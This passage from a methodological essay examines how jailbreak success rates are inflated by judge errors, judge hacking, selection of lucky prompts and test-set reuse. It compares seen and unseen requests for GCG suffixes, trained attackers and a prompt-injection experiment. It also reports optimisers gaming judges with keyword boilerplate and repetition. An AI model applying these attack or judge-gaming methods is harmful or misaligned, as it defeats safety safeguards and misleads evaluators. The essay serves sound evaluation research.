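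On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This result understates their accuracy on ordinary output, because the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. It is more relevant to jailbreak searches, which save the responses a judge has accepted.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted responses for each request. If each accepted response is really harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m is harmful is

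1 − (1 − p)^m.

When p = 22%, this is 22% with one accepted response and 92% with ten. When p = 2%, as on Biroli's hardest requests, it is only 18% with ten.

### Attacks that learn the judge's weaknesses

An attack optimised on the judge's score can find prompts that cause the judge to make mistakes, while random sampling only produces them by chance. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts any response with a certain style of opening, and the model uses that opening 2.3% of the time. With 40 random attempts per request, the judge records at least one false success on 61% of the requests where every attempt actually failed. A search that keeps whatever raises the score can find prompts that produce the opening every time, which pushes the false-positive rate per attempt from 2.3% towards 100%. Because the opening works for any request, the attack scores just as well on new ones.

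Schwinn and colleagues call random sampling "implicit" judge hacking and optimisation on the judge's score "explicit" judge hacking. Their example of explicit hacking is GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search for a suffix. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on a multi-turn attack, points out that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others with the same structure. The attack also uses the judge's verdict on the last response to plan its next message, so one mistaken verdict can change the rest of the conversation.

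A search must find a weakness before it can exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a judge rewards a model after checking its answers against a reference. In that setting, the opportunity to learn a trick depends on how often the model produces it, how often the judge accepts it, and how many responses the training includes. In a deliberately flawed test case, exploitation took on the order of 300 rewarded responses. If a trick appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the trick earns a reward in about one response in 250, so a short search may never learn it, but a long training run has many chances to.

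Several teams have seen automated searches overfit the judge. An attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning used repetition to earn a high score without providing meaningful evidence about the defence. They recommend reading the attacks as well as tracking the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns self-improving agents in general, describes an optimiser that began every explanation with a block of boilerplate full of keywords that raised the judge's score.

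*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker by self-play and adds two filters to prevent such tricks. The first rejects attacks whose prompt already contains the forbidden content and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The response to such a prompt does contain harmful text, but it tells the user nothing new. The second rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user.

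Developers can overfit the judge too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports adjusting a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. A judge's validation figure therefore has the same weakness as an ASR if the developers tuned the judge on the responses used to validate it.

Even so, attacks optimised on an imperfect judge can make real progress. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes an attack model that keeps training during the attack. A different judge model, Gemini-3-Flash, rescored the final responses under two sets of instructions. The stricter set lowered all the success rates, but on every target model the trained attacker still beat an untrained one given the same number of attempts. But the second judge may make some of the same errors as the first, especially as one set of instructions was the HarmBench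 prompt used for the main results.

Human labels avoid that problem. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) optimised an attack on a judge's score, had people check the responses the judge accepted, and corrected the ASR with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^m. The correction lowered the rate, particularly for a model with a strong defence, but the optimised attack still clearly outperformed the method it started from. In both papers, the judge's errors inflated the success rates but did not explain the improvement.

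### Prompts that worked once

Now suppose the judge is perfect and only the model's responses vary. A search tries 100 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 10% chance of success. About ten prompts work, and the team saves them. Each saved prompt has succeeded on its only try, but if the team reruns all ten once, only about one will work. Rerunning a single saved prompt ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one more success.

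The prompts in a real search differ in quality, so a success is some evidence that a prompt is good. If p is a prompt's chance of success and varies from prompt to prompt, the average rerun rate of the prompts that worked once is

E[p²] / E[p] = mean of p + (variance of p / mean of p).

If all prompts have p = 10%, the variance is zero and the rerun rate is 10%. If half have p = 20% and the other half never work, the mean is still 10%, but every saved prompt comes from the half with p = 20%, so the rerun rate is 20%.

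The first success is still genuine, and it counts toward an any-of-K rate for an attacker who runs a new search each time. But it is a mistake to treat that rate as the success rate of the saved prompts, for example when another team reuses them as a static attack set to test a defence.

Using the Best-of-N attack, Hughes and colleagues got GPT-4o to comply with 89% of harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78%, within 10,000 attempts. When they sent the successful prompts again, only about 20% of the responses were harmful. They conclude that the attack works mainly by adding variety to the model's inputs, and that no particular alteration is especially effective.

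More recent papers report the same problem. In *The Great Pretender*, the engineers describe trying prompts from a published attack with an 80% ASR on their own target model, where the prompts worked in only 5 of 10 attempts. *JailWAM* (2026), which studies attacks on robot controllers, tested 1,000 prompts from each of several language models. Every prompt had worked from at least one starting arrangement of the scene, but the share that kept working fell as the researchers added more arrangements. Some drop is inevitable if a prompt has to succeed in all of them, so the size of the drop matters more than the fact that it occurred.

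The main experiment in *The Great Pretender* mostly measures luck with the judge. The paper ran four attacks on five small and medium-sized open models and counted a saved prompt as successful only if it passed ten checks by a Llama Guard judge. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points compared with a single check. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so it came from random variation in the judge's verdicts, not from the target model.

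Requiring ten passes is also strict, since a response that the judge accepts 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing all ten checks. The gap between the two rates therefore includes borderline and even clearly harmful responses, so it doesn't directly measure how much the single check overstated the success rate. Some of the results rest on only ten requests.

Evaluators can try to remove the target model's randomness by always taking its most probable next word, as HarmBench does, but the result is a poor guide to how often a saved prompt would work for a user whose model samples its words. Commercial models may vary even at that setting, a temperature of zero. In a side experiment, *The Great Pretender* sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times at a temperature of zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

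Sampling several responses to each prompt gives a better estimate of how well it works, provided that the evaluator doesn't keep only the best one. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that the measured success rate rose with the number of responses, mostly over the first few. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, drew ten responses to each of 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models. They call a prompt's highest judge score its "success" and its average score its "strength", so a prompt with one perfect response and nine refusals has a success of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Prompts with high strength on one model tended to work on other models too, most reliably when the two models represented text in similar ways.

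## Do reused test sets mislead in ordinary machine learning?

Machine learning researchers have tuned models on the same public test sets for years, so their field has the best evidence on how much harm this does in practice. In the worst case, after k adaptive evaluations on n items, a score can be off by about √(k/n). Researchers who looked for errors of that size in image classification and online competitions found very little sign of them, probably because of features that most jailbreak tests lack.

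### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. After both had been in heavy use for almost ten years, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took images from the original sources, repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on the new test sets.

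Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. A fall like this has three possible parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the overstatement of accuracy caused by tuning on the old test set. The distribution gap is the drop in accuracy that occurs if the new images are harder. Sampling error was only about one point, but the other two gaps cannot be separated for a single classifier.

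The explanations predict different patterns across many classifiers. If tuning on the test set had caused the falls, the newer, higher-scoring classifiers should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning. But the best CIFAR-10 classifier fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older type fell by 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

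Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. To test how easily this can happen, they made three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how many of the hired labellers had picked each image for its category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 lower on another and 2.1 higher on the third. Anyone who writes new harmful requests to check an old jailbreak result faces the same problem, because a small change in difficulty can look like overfitting.

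The experiment doesn't rule out adaptive overfitting that raised all scores by the same amount, because that would leave the ranking unchanged. Recht and colleagues say that detecting it would probably take a new test set drawn at random from the same source as the old one.

### What happened in 120 competitions

Kaggle's competitions come close to that design. The organisers divide a hidden test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but scores on the private part decide the winner. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the competitors overfitted the public part.

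Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared scores on the public and private parts of the test set in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was under 2 points and went in either direction about equally often. Among the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public part, the differences were still only about one point in the four contests with the most submissions. Large differences were more common than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, so mild overfitting probably occurred.

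Five of the 34 contests had larger differences. Roelofs and colleagues traced each to a very small test set or a split that wasn't random.

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting text in images | 90 | 210 | Small test set |
| Korean machine learning contest | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Sentiment of reviews | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
| Decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Data from only seven people, split by person |
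| Recognising floor surfaces from robot sensors | 852 | 853 | Split not random |

The first three are about as large as the common jailbreak test sets. Their large gaps don't prove that competitors overfitted them, and Roelofs and colleagues don't count them as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Noise could also produce large gaps. If a submission is right on half of 300 items and the items are randomly divided into sets of 90 and 210, the difference in accuracy between the two sets has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The split would affect similar submissions in similar ways, so averaging over them wouldn't remove the noise.

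Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to guard against adaptive overfitting, but one contest may be an exception. It asked competitors to predict how people vote and drew 35,247 submissions, the most of any contest scored by accuracy, yet its public and private scores agreed closely. Their paper's main text lists 249,344 public items for this contest, while the appendix lists 696. If the appendix is right, a test set not much larger than AdvBench showed little sign of overfitting after years' worth of ordinary reuse in one contest.

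### Why there was so little overfitting

Mania and colleagues argue that similar models make similar errors. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. A test set that happens to be easy for one classifier is usually easy for similar ones too, so chance has less effect on which one scores highest.

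These percentages imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two classifiers' results. By the formula for variants with correlated results, this reduces selection bias by a little over a third. Mania and colleagues instead calculate how many classifiers a test set can measure accurately. Even without similarity, 50,000 images are enough to measure about 257,000 classifiers to within one point, with 95% confidence, if researchers fix the classifiers in advance. Similarity raises that number about fourfold, and much further under an additional assumption. So the size of the test set alone provides much of the protection.

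Many possible labels also reduce the bias from reusing a test set. In the example with templates A and B, a bad rule was as useful as a good one because the evaluator could reverse it. With 1,000 possible labels, an evaluator who learns that a guess is wrong still has 999 others to choose from. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, the number of scores needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of labels.

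They also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose. Their best attack started from a good classifier and gained about 3 points with 5,000 scores on 50,000 images. At the same ratio of scores to items, the majority vote between templates A and B gained 10 points. The most effective strategy chose only among the labels that the classifier ranked highest for each image, and keeping just the top two makes the problem almost binary again.

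Real analysts may pay more attention to recent results or stay close to their earlier ideas, unlike the majority vote, which draws on every earlier score. In *Natural analysts in adaptive data analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) proved better guarantees for such analysts. In one case, as Mania and colleagues describe it, the analyst can't freely use information from queries made long ago.

Blum and Hardt suggested another reason, that researchers mostly react when a model clearly beats the previous record and so, in effect, follow the Ladder without knowing it. These explanations are compatible, and Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one over another.

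### Recent measurements

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested reuse under controlled conditions in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. They picked one version by its score on the test set and one by its score on separate validation data, then compared the two versions' test-set scores. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight models on each of five tasks, training 36,000 versions in total. The table covers three of the tasks.

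| Task | Examples available | Average gain from picking on the test set | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 41% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 13% |

When there was no gain, it was almost always because both methods had picked the same version. The ranking of the eight models stayed nearly the same, since picking on the test set raised all their scores by similar amounts. A comparison would still favour a model tuned on the test set over one tuned on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues note that random search is a weak test of adaptivity, because no version depends on the results of earlier ones.

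Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied searches that use earlier results. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, in some cases over several hundred rounds, and showed the agents only a validation score after each round. The agents' scores on a separate hidden set rose along with their validation scores, with no sign of overfitting.

The likely reason is that the winning strategies were simple to describe. A second agent had to rebuild each improved model from the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens, without access to the validation data. It came within 5% of the original's score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Since such a short description can contain little information about individual validation items, the improvements must have come mostly from choices that work well in general.

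In another experiment, agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best did as well as agents that saw the full score. Bertran and colleagues used this restriction to prove a guarantee. With at most 50 models and 7 improvements, the feedback can take about 14 million forms by the seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation items, the guarantee then gives a margin of error of 4.7 points with 95% confidence. The same calculation for 100 harmful requests gives a margin of 33 points.

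In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) found that reuse becomes riskier when a benchmark scores several things. Users may weight the criteria differently, so more submissions can count as the best in some respect, and each new best submission reveals something about the test set. They proved that if the number of criteria is fixed, the test set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, which is as bad as for arbitrary adaptive queries.

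They then attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their method resembles the vote between templates A and B. They created thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, and combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one version, they saw a rule's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, they saw a rule's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every criterion and better on one.

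With overall scores, the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. With scores for each criterion, this happened in 95.2% of trials. The final rule never ranked first on the held-out questions. Allouah and Duchi designed the attack to overfit and leave open how often ordinary development overfits. Jailbreak benchmarks often give similarly detailed feedback, such as results for each hazard category.

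### Leaked test items are a different problem

A language model can also score too high because its training data included the test items. This leakage differs from adaptive overfitting because it can happen even if the developers never look at a score. Adaptive overfitting can occur when developers make choices based on test scores, so keeping the items secret doesn't prevent it.

A popular check for leakage is to write new items in the style of an old benchmark. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many leading models lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more. Adaptive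 overfitting alone would not explain that pattern, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the GSM8K problems.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes selection bias on Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. This bias can occur without leaked items or a fixed test set. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

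Bertran and colleagues deliberately produced leakage by giving their agents full access to the validation items and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data, often because the agents had trained their models on validation items. A second agent working from a 128-token description failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. This experiment provides little evidence about how much harm comes from reusing scores alone.

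In jailbreak tests, leakage can bias the measured success rate in either direction. If the target model's developers trained it to refuse the published requests, the rate will be lower than it would be on new requests. The rate may be higher than on new requests if someone trained an attack model on the published ones.

### Why jailbreak tests have less protection

Jailbreak test sets are much smaller than ImageNet's, and all the common ones have far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 0.2 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images and 5 points on 100 harmful requests. Luck can therefore put a mediocre jailbreak in first place, though it barely changes an ImageNet ranking.

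It is also doubtful that jailbreak test sets get the protection that image classification gets from having many labels. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, just as a jailbreak attempt succeeds or fails, but a random guess among 1,000 labels is almost never right, so its score reveals little. Jailbreak templates often succeed on a large share of requests, so failures as well as successes can inform a rule for choosing between two such templates. If nearly every prompt fails, however, a failure reveals little about which prompt would work, and overfitting becomes harder again.

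Kaggle competitors usually see only an overall score, and the AI agents that avoided overfitting saw at most that. Jailbreak developers normally see the result for every request, and the results from a single run can be enough to fit a rule perfectly to the test set.

Automated search also allows far more attempts. Competitors in the busiest contest in the Kaggle study made 132,097 submissions in total, while GCG makes 256,000 queries to find a single suffix. The number of queries matters most when the program tunes that suffix on the whole test set. A program can also store every result and use it later, unlike the forgetful analysts that Zrnic and Hardt describe, though a simpler search that keeps only its current best prompt may be more like them.

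Similarity between variants may still limit overfitting to the test set when the variants are minor rewordings of one template, but it would help little when they differ as much as the three PAIR templates.

Short descriptions may also protect some jailbreaks from overfitting. Another researcher could rebuild an attack from the description "Write the request in a letter code and teach the code through examples" without seeing the test requests. If the rebuilt attack works about as well, the strategy's success probably doesn't depend on details of those requests. A suffix of 20 apparently random tokens can't be summarized this way, so the best check is to run it on new requests.

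## Do tuned jailbreaks work on requests they were not tuned on?

To measure directly how much tuning inflates a success rate, researchers can run the finished attack on both the requests used to tune it (seen requests) and others (unseen requests), but few have published both rates. In most of their comparisons, the two rates are fairly close or too uncertain to tell apart, but in one case an attacker succeeded on 67% of the seen requests and only 6% of the unseen ones.

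Even without overfitting, an attack may succeed less often on new requests because they are harder, as may be the case with the rebuilt image test sets, or because they are of a different kind. Splitting one list at random makes these differences zero on average, although a small split can still be uneven.

### One suffix for many requests

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced GCG, contains the oldest comparison between requests an attack was tuned on and requests it was not. The researchers tuned one suffix on 25 AdvBench requests, then ran it on those 25 and on 100 others. They did the same with AutoPrompt, an older search method.

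| Method | Target model | 25 seen requests | 100 unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 98% |
| GCG | Llama 2 7B | 88% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% |
| AutoPrompt | Llama 2 7B | 36% | 35% |

None of the gaps is larger than 4 points, so little or no overfitting occurred. The description-length bound could not have ruled out complete overfitting to 25 requests, because a suffix of 20 tokens takes about 300 bits to describe. One likely reason for the small gaps is that GCG tunes the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, which helps with almost any harmful request, instead of tuning the success rate directly.

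The comparison is imprecise because it includes only 25 seen requests. The 4-point gap on Llama 2 has a 95% interval from about −11 to +19 points. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, including 24 requests for bomb-making instructions counted by Souly and colleagues. A random sample of 25 AdvBench requests has about a 70% chance of including at least one of these, and another 100 would include four or five on average. The unseen rate therefore measures how well the suffix works on similar requests, some of which barely differ from the seen ones.

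### Suffixes tuned on one request

A suffix tuned on a single request is not directly optimized to work on any other. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma 2 2B, each tuned on one AdvBench request. They then tested the suffixes on 741 requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

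Luck explains little of this spread, so the suffixes do differ in how widely they work. Picking the best of 1,200 suffixes by its score on 741 independently drawn requests would introduce a selection bias of at most about 7 points.

How well a suffix works on other requests also depends on the target model. In a smaller experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues tuned a suffix on each of ten requests, three times per request, for each of three models. The average suffix worked on 35% of other requests on Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11% on Gemma 2 2B and 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. They also tuned one suffix per model on all ten requests at once. No single-request suffix did better than this one on Gemma, but about a third of them worked on more requests than it did on each of the other two models.

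They traced part of the variation to how a suffix acts inside the model. Some suffixes dominate the information the model draws on just before it starts to answer, and crowd out the request. Across 350 suffixes, the strength of this effect correlated at 0.55 with how widely the suffix worked. The relationship also appeared when they measured the effect on a single random request. A suffix that works by crowding out the request should depend less on the request's content, which may be why some suffixes transfer so well.

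In the 2023 experiments, GCG jailbroke Vicuna on 99 of 100 requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each. Any one of those suffixes would probably succeed less often on the other 99 requests.

### Attackers trained on 15 requests

In newer attacks, researchers often train a language model to write the prompts, using reinforcement learning to reward prompts that score well. The trained model can write a new prompt for each request, but it may have learned to attack only the requests it was trained on.

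The most detailed data come from Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They tested two defences that train a model to treat a disguised harmful request like the plain version. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's outputs, and activation consistency training (ACT) works on its internal activations. They applied each defence to five models and trained a separate attacker from scratch against each of the ten combinations.

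Each attacker trained on 15 requests, producing about 1,800 prompts. Shah and colleagues had first tried training on 100 requests, but this was less efficient and gave poorer results. They then tested each attacker on the 15 training requests and 85 unseen ones, giving it eight sessions of five rounds for each request. In every round after the first, it could read its earlier prompts, the target's responses and the judge's scores. A request counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts succeeded. The table gives the results with 95% intervals.

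| Target model | Defence | 15 seen requests | 85 unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | BCT | 67% (42–85) | 6% (3–13) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BCT | 60% (36–80) | 31% (22–42) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | ACT | 47% (25–70) | 30% (21–41) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | ACT | 0% (0–20) | 0% (0–4) |
| Qwen3-8B | ACT | 0% (0–20) | 0% (0–4) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ACT | 0% (0–20) | 1% (0–7) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BCT | 0% (0–20) | 1% (0–7) |
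| Gemma-4-E4B | BCT | 53% (30–75) | 58% (47–68) |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 20% (7–45) | 31% (22–42) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ACT | 0% (0–20) | 14% (8–24) |

On average, the attackers broke 25% of the seen requests and 17% of the unseen ones. Most of this difference comes from the first row, without which the averages are 20% and 18%. The measured rate was higher on the unseen requests in five of the ten cases, although Shah and colleagues describe the seen rates as upper bounds on what the attacker can do.

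Fifteen requests are too few to measure the gap. When both rates are near 50%, its standard error is

√( 0.25/15 + 0.25/85 ) ≈ 0.14,

so the 95% interval extends about 27 points either way. Adding unseen requests would hardly help, because the 15 seen ones contribute almost all of the error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, a researcher would need about 390 requests in each group, more than HarmBench contains in total.

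Some of the striking differences in the table could therefore be luck. For Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the attacker succeeded on 35 of the 100 requests. If being seen made no difference, nine or more of those successes would be among the 15 seen requests about 3% of the time. One such result in ten comparisons is not very surprising. If the true success rate for ACT on the same model were 14% for both seen and unseen requests, the attacker would still fail on all 15 seen requests about one time in ten.

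Against Phi-4 with BCT, however, the attacker broke 10 of the 15 seen requests and only 5 of the other 85, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Attackers did no better on the seen requests in most of the other cases, which suggests that those requests were not easier in general. Unless they were easier only for this model with this defence, the attacker probably learned prompts that were specific to them. Each combination had only one training run, so nobody knows whether a second attacker would have done the same.

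The attacker also searched for prompts on the unseen requests, with 40 attempts and feedback after each round. The gap therefore measures only what the attacker gained from training on particular requests. If someone reused its successful prompts unchanged on other requests, the gap could be much larger.

The comparison also can't show whether the attacker learned to fool the judge. The same StrongREJECT judge supplied the training reward, the feedback during the test and the final result, so a trick that fooled it would raise both rates. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) avoids part of this problem by scoring the final responses with two evaluators that were not used in the attacks.

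### A larger comparison with prompt injection

Shah and colleagues ran a second experiment, on prompt injection, with many more seen cases. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model is processing for someone else. The attacker had to make the model begin its reply with "Hacked!", so a simple text check could replace the judge. The researchers trained each attacker on 100 tasks and tested it on those and 108 unseen ones, with eight attempts per task.

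Across the ten combinations of model and defence, the attacker's success rate was on average about 2 points higher on seen tasks than on unseen ones. The largest gap was 11 points, for Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, where the attacker succeeded on 92% of seen tasks and 81% of unseen ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate was about 5 points higher on unseen tasks with either defence. The standard error of each gap is at most 7 points, half that of the jailbreak comparison.

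This suggests that large gaps are not typical of trained attackers. But every task used the same hidden instruction, so the attacks were less likely to become specific to particular tasks than they would be with a varied list of harmful requests.

### Eight seen requests and 39 unseen ones

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on eight requests chosen at random from a set of 47 about dangerous materials and illicit drugs, then tested them on all 47. They compared three ways of training the attacker: practising on the real target from the start (direct training), starting with a weakened version that rarely refuses and moving towards the real one (a curriculum), and earning a substitute reward based on the weakened version's responses. The table gives the average success rate on the 39 unseen requests, with one attempt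 per request.

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Substitute reward | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Training on eight requests was enough to produce attackers that worked on many others. But all 47 requests came from a narrow range of topics, so the result is weak evidence about other topics, such as fraud or harassment. Another limitation is that the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the responses in both training and testing.

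Burzyński and colleagues also plot the rates for the eight seen requests, and the substitute reward had the highest average on both groups. They estimated each request's success rate precisely, using 256 prompts, but the average for the seen group still rests on only eight requests. If true success rates differ between requests with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over a random eight has a standard error of about 11 points, however many prompts the researchers run.

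They trained three attackers with each method, and the results show that a single run can be misleading. With direct training on Gemma, two attackers had essentially no success, so the third must have succeeded about 21% of the time to bring the average to 7.0%.

The number of training requests also changed which method looked best. When a separate attacker was trained for each of several difficult requests and tested on that same request, the curriculum had the highest average in all 12 comparisons. The substitute reward won when one attacker had to handle many requests, but the single-request results alone gave no reason to expect this.

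### When software designs the attack

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to invent the search method itself. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent writes an attack algorithm, tests it, studies the result and tries again, up to 100 times. In one experiment, the agent developed algorithms for attacking a safety filter using a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested those algorithms on 40 unseen requests. The table compares the best algorithm from each of two runs with three published ones. The loss measures how far the filter is from giving the output the attacker wants, so lower is better for the attacker.

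| Algorithm | Unseen success rate | Loss on unseen requests | Loss on the seen request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 2 | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Agent, run 1 | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

TAO had the lowest loss on the seen request and the worst results on the others, so a researcher who chose among these five algorithms by their results on the seen request would have picked the weakest. With only one seen request, part of the difference between its results and those on the others could come from that request being easy, but an easy request alone wouldn't reverse the order of the algorithms.

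The 75% and 80% also have a selection bias, because the researchers chose the algorithm from each run with the highest success rate on the unseen requests. The agent never saw those results, so the 100 algorithms can be treated as fixed in advance, and the bias is at most √( ln 100 / 80 ), or 24 points. The actual bias is probably much smaller, since many of the algorithms were related and some were clearly weaker. Even a 24-point bias would not account for all of the second run's 32-point lead over I-GCG.

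*Claudini* also shows overfitting from ordinary tuning. The researchers used a standard program to adjust the settings of 25 published attacks, with 100 trials for each, on the task of making a model produce random strings of tokens. The loss on the strings used for tuning kept falling, while the loss on other strings stopped improving. The agent's algorithms, developed on the same kind of task, kept improving on both sets of strings. One of them later succeeded on all 50 test cases in a prompt injection experiment against a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 82% for the best tuned attack. This is unusually strong evidence of transfer because both the task and the model were new to the agent.

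In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve an attacker model's instructions. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites a program or text and builds on the versions that score best. The attacker's success rate with one attempt rose from 20% to 26%. The researchers had tested an earlier version on 100 requests from their test set, with 20 runs per request, but they don't mention using separate requests to measure the 26%.

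If AlphaEvolve used the same 100 requests to choose the instructions, luck could account for much of the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that success rates vary between requests with a standard deviation of 30 points, giving each version's average a standard error of 3 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the highest-scoring of 36 equally good versions would score, on average, 4.5 points above its true success rate. The improvement may be entirely real, but a test on new requests would have shown whether it was.

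Kramár and colleagues met this problem in another part of the same project, when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's internal activations. They believe a large early improvement came from the search "climbing randomness", and the final designs improved less on test data than they had during the search. They advise others to track results on held-out data throughout. The project also had a scoring failure. Some early versions of the attacker wrote prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Testing on new requests would not have exposed this failure.

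### Few papers report both rates

Shah and colleagues, Burzyński and colleagues, and the 2023 suffix paper report success rates both for the requests used for tuning and for unseen requests. *Claudini* reports the loss for both groups but the success rate only for unseen requests.

An attack's success rate on requests it was not tuned on is enough to forecast how it will do on similar requests. For instance, *David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports that a trained attacker succeeded on 67.0% of very difficult unseen tasks, compared with 1.7% for the same kind of attacker without the training. The success rate on the requests used for tuning would also let readers estimate how wrong the forecast would have been if no requests had been held out.

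A success rate is harder to use when it mixes requests the attack was tuned on with requests it wasn't. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker on requests from a pool of 7,000 and compared it with other attacks on HarmBench. The attacker had the highest average success rate, at 65%, and the next best attack reached 52%. But the pool included 397 of HarmBench's 510 requests. Since HarmBench reserves only 100 for tuning, at least 297 of these came from the part meant for testing. The paper doesn't report separate results for requests inside and outside the pool, though Guo and colleagues could have calculated them without running anything new, because they knew which requests they had used.

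Some attacks have no split between tuning requests and held-out requests. For example, Nasr and colleagues let their trained attacker refine its prompt over five rounds on the same test case and counted the best result. This measures how well the attacker searches for a prompt that works on that case, rather than whether the prompt transfers to other cases.

### How to tell overfitting from harder requests

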